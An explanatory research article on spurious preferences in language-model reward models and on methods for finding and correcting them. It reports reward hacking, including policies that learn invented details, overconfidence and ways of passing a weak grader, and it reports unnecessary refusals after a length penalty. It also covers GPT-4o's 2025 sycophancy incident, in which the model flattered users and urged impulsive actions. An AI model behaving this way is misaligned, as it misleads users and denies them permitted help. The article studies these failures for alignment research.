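A year before the goblins, a change in rewards contributed to a more serious failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

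OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

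A reward can do this without being badly wrong itself. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.4 for flattery, the thumbs reward adds 0.6, and training uses a weighted average of the two. Flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.10 when the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, but raises it by 0.10 at 50%. The effect changes sign at 40%, yet anyone who tested either reward separately would find it unchanged. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described something similar. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company says that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have tipped the balance when combined.

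Sycophancy is only partly a matter of style, but a change in tone could get through OpenAI's checks in the same way. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those users were reacting quickly, much as people do when they press the thumbs-up button, so a model trained to please one group was likely to please the other.

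## Can unsuspected style preferences be found before they do harm?

OpenAI began counting mentions of goblins because a safety researcher happened to notice a few. Tests such as RATE also depend on someone naming the attribute first. A developer could test a reward model for length, formatting, tone and sycophancy, find nothing wrong, and still miss a reward for creature metaphors.

Researchers have tried to rely less on this guesswork, mostly by having language models suggest what to test. These efforts have revealed some preferences that few people would have thought of, including higher rewards for text with three spaces between words.

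### Starting from a list

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's individual choices using a list of 15 attributes, such as assertiveness, complexity and correctness. Suppose the model scores response A above response B. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in both responses, then rewrites A to be worse in that respect and B to be better. A rewrite flips the choice if the worse A scores below the original B, or the better B scores above the original A. The explanation shows whether each rewrite flips the choice.

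The share of pairs that an attribute flips is a rough measure of the reward model's sensitivity to it, because the share also depends on how close the original scores were. A rewrite that lowers the preferred response's reward by 0.5 will flip the choice if the original scores were 0.3 apart, but not if they were 2 apart.

The method can reveal surprises even with a fixed list of attributes. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, one small reward model correctly preferred a response that avoided the question. But the model rewarded that response more when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user, and also when GPT-4o added false information. Two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, also preferred some disrespectful rewrites. The list already included appropriateness and correctness, so the surprise was the direction of the effect, and the method would have missed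 an attribute that wasn't on the list.

### Training a model to propose explanations

*RewardExplainer* does without the list by training a small language model, the explainer, to propose its own explanations:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations of the reward model's choices on 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, for example that the higher-scored response "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".
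3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. The reward model scores both rewrites.
4. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. DPO then trains the explainer to favour explanations that pass over ones that don't.

The researchers tested the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. These are the success rates for the reward model FsfairX, with an explainer built on Qwen3-4B:

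| Source of the explanations | Adding raises the reward | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes chosen from a fixed list | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before DPO | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

That 48.4% was the highest two-way success rate after DPO across three reward models and three explainers, and the lowest was 38%. Even in the best case, more than half of the explanations failed in at least one direction, so each one needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

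A failure doesn't prove that the reward model ignores the behaviour. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about half would succeed in each direction, but attributes from the fixed list succeeded less than 30% of the time. In many of those failures, the attribute probably didn't distinguish the two responses, so there was nothing sensible to add or remove.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If correct explanations always passed and the rest were meaningless, with edits that moved the reward at random, a quarter of the meaningless ones would pass both tests by luck. An overall pass rate of 48.4% would then mean that 31% of the explanations were correct, and that about a third of those that passed did so by luck. The true share of correct explanations could be higher or lower, but the size of the change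 in reward is worth checking as well as its direction.

The edits can also change more than the explanation describes. One user asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation was that the reward model favours a direct answer before any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original had said that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly", so the edit improved the content as well as the order. Removing the direct opening from a better response, which still said later that cattle can't fly, lowered the reward by only 1.31. In another example, the rewriter added "According to the statement" to a short answer and also corrected "system" to "systems". A double rewrite is meant to cancel such unintended changes, but this test compares each rewrite with the untouched original.

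To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model had disagreed with a human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped these into six suspected biases. Three were familiar: padding, polished language and assertive wording. The others were repeating the user's details back to them, covering related topics they hadn't asked about, and adding precise-sounding ranges of uncertainty. The paper's example of the last is adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, although nothing in the user's question supports that figure.

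### Searching for preferences that a judge rejects

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested attributes across many prompts instead of explaining one pair at a time. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They counted an attribute as a bias if adding it raised the average reward but made a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the response.

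Six open language models answered prompts on 20 topics. Another language model read the answers with their scores and proposed attributes that might explain the differences. The researchers didn't tell this model that they were looking for biases, so that it wouldn't just list well-known ones. They tested each proposal by rewriting answers, had a language model write variations on the most promising proposals, and repeated this for several rounds. Finally, they repeated the test on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies, since an effect that appears with several rewriters is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits.

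The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed the final test. Trying variations led the search to triple spaces even though its first proposal was wrong. One sampled answer about politics contained a typo, so the first proposal was that the reward model favoured typos. Typos lowered the reward, and repeated words lowered it more, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

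More worryingly, the search found that the reward model favoured made-up quotations from officials in answers to questions about events that had never happened. Wang and colleagues therefore tested invented details in general, which raised the reward by 2.52. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to labellers choosing the invented version 93% of the time, whereas the judge chose it 16% of the time.

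Some preferences appeared only for certain kinds of request. On a broad mix of 512 prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that raised the reward. On requests for how-to guides, lists raised it too. A developer who tested only the broad mix would have missed this reward model's preference for lists.

### Patterns in the data and features inside the model

Another approach is to search the preference data before testing any reward model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns as short programs, such as one that checks whether a response has more than 300 words. They then measured automatically how well each pattern predicted the labels, and kept the patterns that also predicted the labels in held-out data.

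They applied this search to each of the six parts of RewardBench 2. The table shows some of the patterns it found. The last column is calculated from the odds ratios they report.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the response | Label | With the pattern | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
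| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |

The Focus result points in the opposite direction from the known bias towards formatting, although Ravuru and Srivastava see it as support for that bias. Long and heavily formatted answers are usually the wrong choice in Focus, so a reward model that overvalued them would do badly there, while one that had overcorrected for length would do well. The pattern is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores than for learning what reward models favour.

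Finding a pattern in the data doesn't show that any model uses it. For ordinary text classifiers, *UNMASK* also removes the pattern and checks whether the prediction changes. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, one pattern of opposing words, such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold. Removing it had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers tested. *UNMASK* didn't run this step on a reward model, so its RewardBench 2 results only suggest patterns to test.

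Researchers can also look for style preferences inside the reward model. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, split the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter reward model into 32,000 features at each of six layers. They removed the most promising features one at a time to see which changed the reward most. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised it, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

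Removing the features behind these effects usually explained only part of the change in reward, so the list of features was incomplete. The reward model, trained on HH-RLHF, was also weak. Riggs thought the method, as it stood, was unlikely to find spurious features across a large dataset without a starting hypothesis. Wang and colleagues also had less success with sparse autoencoders in their first experiments. For now, the features may be more useful for checking rewrites. For example, shortening an answer might also remove its final full stop, and researchers could use the features to check whether that affected the reward.

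### Deciding what counts as a fault

All these methods find attributes that predict or change the reward, but someone still has to decide whether each one is spurious. Wang and colleagues found that ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, equivalent to labellers choosing that version 71% of the time. The judge chose it 50% of the time. Their definition of a bias requires the judge to prefer answers without the attribute, so this one didn't count. But if users also have no preference, the entire 0.9 is excess, and a policy could learn to end every coding answer that way.

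A judge can also share the reward model's faults. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similar preference, this search would miss a reward for flattery because the judge would favour flattering answers too.

Using human labels, as *RewardExplainer* does, avoids that problem but adds noise. Raters often disagree, so a reward model that disagrees with a single label may well be right. Some attributes are also faults only in some contexts. One of the 17 candidate attributes was a suggestion, made to people who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, that they see a mental health professional if the topic was causing them distress. Wang and colleagues considered this undesirable. It could seem condescending to someone who was merely curious, but it might be the most useful sentence in a reply to someone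 who was frightened.

I think the best use of these searches is to produce a shortlist for people to judge. Testing all 17 candidates as thoroughly as Bharadwaj and colleagues tested theirs would take 5,100 human judgements. A large developer could afford that, but couldn't afford to test every attribute anyone could imagine.

### What would it mean to find nothing?

None of *UNMASK*'s 95 candidate patterns predicted the label in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge they can't tell whether there was no pattern to find or their code couldn't express it. A short program can't easily recognise a condescending tone, for example, though it can count headings.

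Planting a preference gives a better idea of what a search can miss. Wang and colleagues added an artificial bonus to the reward for features such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", then checked whether their language model would propose the right attribute. It often did, even when they added enough random noise to nearly drown out the bonus. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature, because those samples gave it little contrast to detect. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

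This is a serious limitation, because strong optimisation can spread an attribute that starts out in one answer in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original policy would have only a 10% chance of containing an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 answers, and a single example would still be easy to overlook. Repeating the search on the policy's new answers during training would help, since the attribute should become easier to find as it spreads.

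Optimisation can spread an attribute even if the reward model doesn't favour it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether reward models favoured the keyword "AI" by comparing responses to 1,000 prompts, written with and without the keyword but with similar content. Four public reward models gave slightly lower average rewards to the responses with the keyword. Yet when the same models scored a policy's own answers for best-of-n selection, the answers with the keyword had the higher average reward, probably because they were better in other ways. Testing the reward model alone would miss this effect, but comparing the policy's answers before and after selection would reveal it.

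## Do corrections remove the preference or move it elsewhere?

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues jargon or length can correct this by changing the preference pairs the model learns from, the weight of each pair, the model's internal state, or the final score. All four kinds of correction have reduced the targeted preference when tested on fixed responses. Their effect on a policy trained with the corrected reward is less clear. The policy may write better answers, or it may just find another way to score well.

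### Adding pairs in which style loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on extra response pairs, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They labelled both responses in each pair of the models' original training data for the attribute they wanted to correct, such as jargon. Where neither response had it, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected one to add it, and the new pair kept the original winner as the preferred response. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the training data wouldn't become too unusual.

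The correction lowered the average miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model and most people disagree, from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also halved the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed, but the results varied widely between attributes.

| Attribute | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
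| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The two attributes that got worse, structure and agreement, are the ones the models had not overvalued before this training. The training pushed the models away from them anyway, because the response with the attribute always loses in the new pairs. With about 100 test pairs per attribute, the smaller changes could partly be noise, but they are in the direction this method should produce.

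The new pairs also never isolate the attribute. Labellers had already judged the winning response better, so each pair would have the same label without the jargon. Pairs labelled as ties would more directly train the reward model to ignore the attribute.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses such ties. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a particular question good, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities. The reward model learns to rank these versions. It also learns from tied pairs, whose responses differ mainly in ways that shouldn't matter. Crome doesn't require a list of spurious attributes in advance.

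Crome's developers also tested its effect on a policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that a policy trained by DPO with Crome's rewards scored 59.9% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.4% for one trained with an uncorrected reward model, and its answers were about 4% shorter. In separate best-of-n tests, selecting answers with Crome raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. All of these results come from one policy model and have no error estimates.

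### Changing how much each pair counts

Reweighting uses the existing pairs. In the earlier example, where the less accurate answer had the headings in only 50 of 1,000 pairs, a developer could count each of those 50 pairs 19 times. The more accurate answer would then have the headings half the time, and a reward model could no longer predict the labels from headings alone.

The drawback is that those 50 pairs now carry as much weight as the other 950. If raters fell for a well-presented mistake in ten of them, those ten errors would count as 190. Balancing can also remove nearly everything a weak reward model has learned. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing their preference data by length, with these results, which Lamparth and colleagues collect:

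| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length, before | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation between reward and length, after | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy lost by the reward model | 8.9 points | 8.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Win rate of the new policy over the ordinary one | not reported | 57% | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On Stack, the balanced reward model was less accurate but trained a better policy, which suggests that some of the lost accuracy had come from predicting labellers' preference for longer answers. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy but left most of the correlation with length.

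*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) chooses the weights more selectively by estimating how the reward model would respond to changes in its training data. This raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style. The gain is large, but it was measured on fixed pairs of answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the paper doesn't isolate the effect on a policy's true quality.

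### Removing a direction from the model's internal state

A reward model can also be corrected without retraining. *One Bias After Another* does this with a linear probe, a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to an attribute. To find the direction for length, the researchers gave the model short and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers called h, at the end of each solution. They then subtracted the average h for short solutions from the average for padded ones and scaled the result to a magnitude of 1 to get the direction, p.

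The dot product p·h measures how far a response's internal state lies along that direction. The correction removes this part of the state before the model computes the reward:

corrected h = h − (p·h)p

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, removing the direction p changes the reward by −(p·h)(w·p). For example, a padded solution might have p·h = 2 and a short one p·h = 0.5, while the final layer subtracts 0.4 for each unit along p. The padded solution then loses 0.8 and the short one 0.2. Removing p eliminates both penalties, so the padded solution gains 0.6 relative to the short one.

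The same formula would cancel a bonus for length, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the reward model favours or penalises length. In the researchers' tests, it reduced DeBERTa's preference for padded solutions and the newer models' penalty for them, without lowering accuracy on unpadded ones. On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, it cut the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

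The correction had little effect on general accuracy. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe and stayed at 70.1% with a similar probe for hedging. The researchers describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals. The measured loss of 0.8 points is better evidence for this than their statistical test, which allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard.

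Correcting with the hedging probe made the models penalise "I'm not entirely sure" less. They still scored direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly, and scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. However, removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a confidence rating of low, medium or high to correct answers and measured whether the reward model scored higher ratings above lower ones on questions it could answer. They varied α, the strength of the correction, which multiplies the part removed.

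| Reward model | Uncorrected | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Higher correlations are better here. Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two-thirds for the two Llama models, whose preference for confident ratings evidently contained more information about whether they were right. At 1.5, the correction reverses the direction.

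For sycophancy, the researchers found no correction strength that worked well. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. They conclude that agreement shares a direction with signals the reward model needs.

SteerRM and BiasReducer, the two methods that raised Hard scores on RM-Bench, also edit reward models from the inside.

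### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest corrections leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its score. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. *Post-Hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts that prediction from the score. The result shows how far above or below other responses of similar length a response scores.

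In its developers' own tests, the calibration method raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained using DPO with the calibrated rewards also had length-controlled win rates roughly 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained with the uncalibrated rewards.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration again in a different setting. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the response it scored highest, with and without calibration. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled responses to all the prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative after calibration for all four leading reward models. It had been positive for three of them and became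 more negative for the fourth.

Both results can hold because prompts that call for longer answers may also get higher scores. Consider four responses to two prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Original reward | Reward after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| A | 200 | 1.1 | −0.54 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| B | 400 | 3.1 | −0.18 |

The straight line that best fits all four responses rises by 0.82 per 100 words, mostly because prompt B has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this line from the scores brings the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. But within each prompt, an extra 100 words raised the score by only 0.1, so subtracting 0.82 turns a small bonus into a penalty of 0.72. Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, so it would now choose the shorter response for both prompts.

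On school mathematics problems, the correlation between length and score within prompts was positive for all five reward models after the correction. This is probably because harder problems had longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve sloped downwards and subtracting it added a bonus for length.

The table gives the correlations within AlpacaEval prompts, along with the win rates of the corrected models' choices over the uncorrected models' choices.

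| Reward model | Uncorrected correlation | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

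The probe did better than the calibration for four of the five reward models. Three of the researchers behind this comparison, Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer, also helped develop the probe. The researchers used the calibration's default strength, although its developers had found that a higher strength worked better on RewardBench. But they also report the probe's failure with AllenAI-Llama-8B, the worst result in the table.

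In that failure, the probe brought the model's correlation with length closer to zero, but its choices still got worse. Calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest bias against length, yet its choices slightly improved. So even the correlation within prompts, which is the more relevant one, doesn't predict whether a correction helps. The calibration's effects on win rates are also small, and the length-controlled win rate isn't fully independent of length.

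The probe raised average best-of-n accuracy in mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa gained 3.6 points. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. The calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 3.6 points.

A correction can also depend on the prompt, since length may be padding in one answer and useful detail in another. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) separates a length score from a quality score, then adds some of the length score back according to what the prompt seems to need. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%, although the new policy's answers were shorter. This result comes from a single training run. In the same study, a policy trained on length-balanced data did worse, winning 25% of its comparisons and losing 45%.

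### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

None of these tests shows whether a policy will exploit something else once length no longer raises its reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this switch reward bias substitution, and looked for it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt (four here) and training favours those that score above the group's average.

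The reward was the reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. The researchers tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, and did four training runs of 600 steps at each value. They asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
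|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the policy also answered more trivia questions incorrectly, stated slightly more confidence in its wrong answers, and expressed confidence that was less predictive of whether it was right. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the policy was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

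Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging because hedges take up tokens. Skywork-Llama-8B already scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, so dropping hedges now raised the reward in two ways. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't measure whether the reward for confidence mattered more after the correction, and they acknowledge that other attributes could have changed too.

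Most of the damage was also to accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. A policy that had only learned to sound more confident would have kept its accuracy. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the policy hadn't lost ability in general, though choosing a letter is very different from producing an answer. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

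The penalty at λ = 8 was harsh, since cutting 34 tokens reduced it by 2.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of that size corresponds to labellers choosing the higher-scoring response 94% of the time. There was also little excess length to remove, because training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped responses at 256. A penalty of λ = 4 brought length back to about where it started, without a statistically clear loss of accuracy. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made responses much shorter than they had been before training.

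The researchers also analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. In the training experiment, though, the policies did not become clearly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

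An earlier experiment by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a different side effect. When they trained three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with a length penalty, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive caution, such as unnecessary refusals. They showed this only with examples. But if the same kind of penalty can lead to overconfidence in one policy and excessive caution in another, a developer can't easily predict which attribute to watch.

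### Why the same audit scores can hide different outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on audit data. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from audit data alone can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every audited response.

Their proof uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. The correction removes length. Since the optimal policy shifts each attribute by its covariance with the reward, divided by β, removing length from the reward changes the other two as follows:

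change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

Both covariances are calculated over the reference policy's responses, but the audit data contain other responses. Results could therefore differ across four reference policies even with the same reward model, correction and audit data. In this version of their example, β and all the variances are 1, so covariances equal correlations.

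| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality if a policy's longer responses tend to be padded, lowers it if they tend to be more thorough, and makes the policy more confident if they tend to be longer because they hedge. The audit data can't show which of these is true of a policy that didn't write the audited responses.

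The formal definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes any change in another spurious attribute, as long as true quality doesn't rise. In the paper's own version of the third row, length and confidence are positively correlated, so the correction makes the policy less confident. That meets the definition, though few people would describe it as exploitation moving to confidence.

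The theorem also depends on the audit data coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. If a developer audits that policy's own responses and knows β, they can estimate the outcome of training by weighting each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. This works badly when training makes rare responses common, since the sample may contain few or none of them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a benchmark score can still be a good guide. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), the rank correlation between ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with reinforcement learning.

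### What it would take to show that a correction worked

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can classify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing their responses for true quality and for every other spurious attribute. This is close to true by definition, because those changes define the outcomes, so the result is mainly useful as a guide to what developers should measure.

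The comparison covers only the attributes a developer thinks to track. A developer who tracks confidence and sycophancy can find that a length correction changed neither, but miss that the policy may have started adding emoji. Averages can also hide changes, for example if the policy becomes more confident about medicine and less confident about history. The developer still needs a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses.

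For a practical test, the researchers recommend best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, using at least two reference policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changes the spread of rewards. A correction that shrinks the spread also weakens the training, so the policy may change less for that reason alone.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and related methods. None reported all the evidence needed. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for the calibration and the probe, that evidence comes from the re-test described above. Another 12 showed that the correction improved a policy, but they didn't track a stated set of other attributes. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

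One of the five corrections is a length penalty for DPO, from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). At one setting of β, the penalty lowered a Reddit-summarisation policy's win rate from about 56% to about 45%.

However, a lack of evidence that corrections work doesn't show that they fail, and some of the reported gains are large. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds training pairs in which the losing response answers a different prompt, so that style alone can't predict the winner. With these pairs, the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and answers became shorter. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a policy trained on a length-corrected reward won 57.5% of comparisons judged by humans, counting ties as half, and also gave shorter answers.

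Substitution could account for part of these gains, since people and language-model judges both tend to favour confident answers, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a 19-point rise. The more reasonable reading is that several corrections have produced policies that judges prefer, but nobody has thoroughly checked whether those policies are also more overconfident or more flattering.

### Do rubrics avoid the problem?

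*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), as Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, suggests that rubrics, which score responses against explicit criteria, can themselves create a preference for length. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a mention of side effects, carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but did no better on criteria that require something to be absent, such as irrelevant detail.

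Judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the policy trained on them 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. These results come from a single training run.

The grader also matters. When a weak language model checked the criteria, the policy learned to pass that model's checks more than to meet the criteria. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. The weak grader accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or that discussed roughly the right topic.

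Giving more weight to criteria about what an answer should leave out would reduce the reward for length, but these criteria can be harder to check. A grader can confirm that an answer mentions side effects by finding one sentence, but has to check every claim to confirm that none are false.
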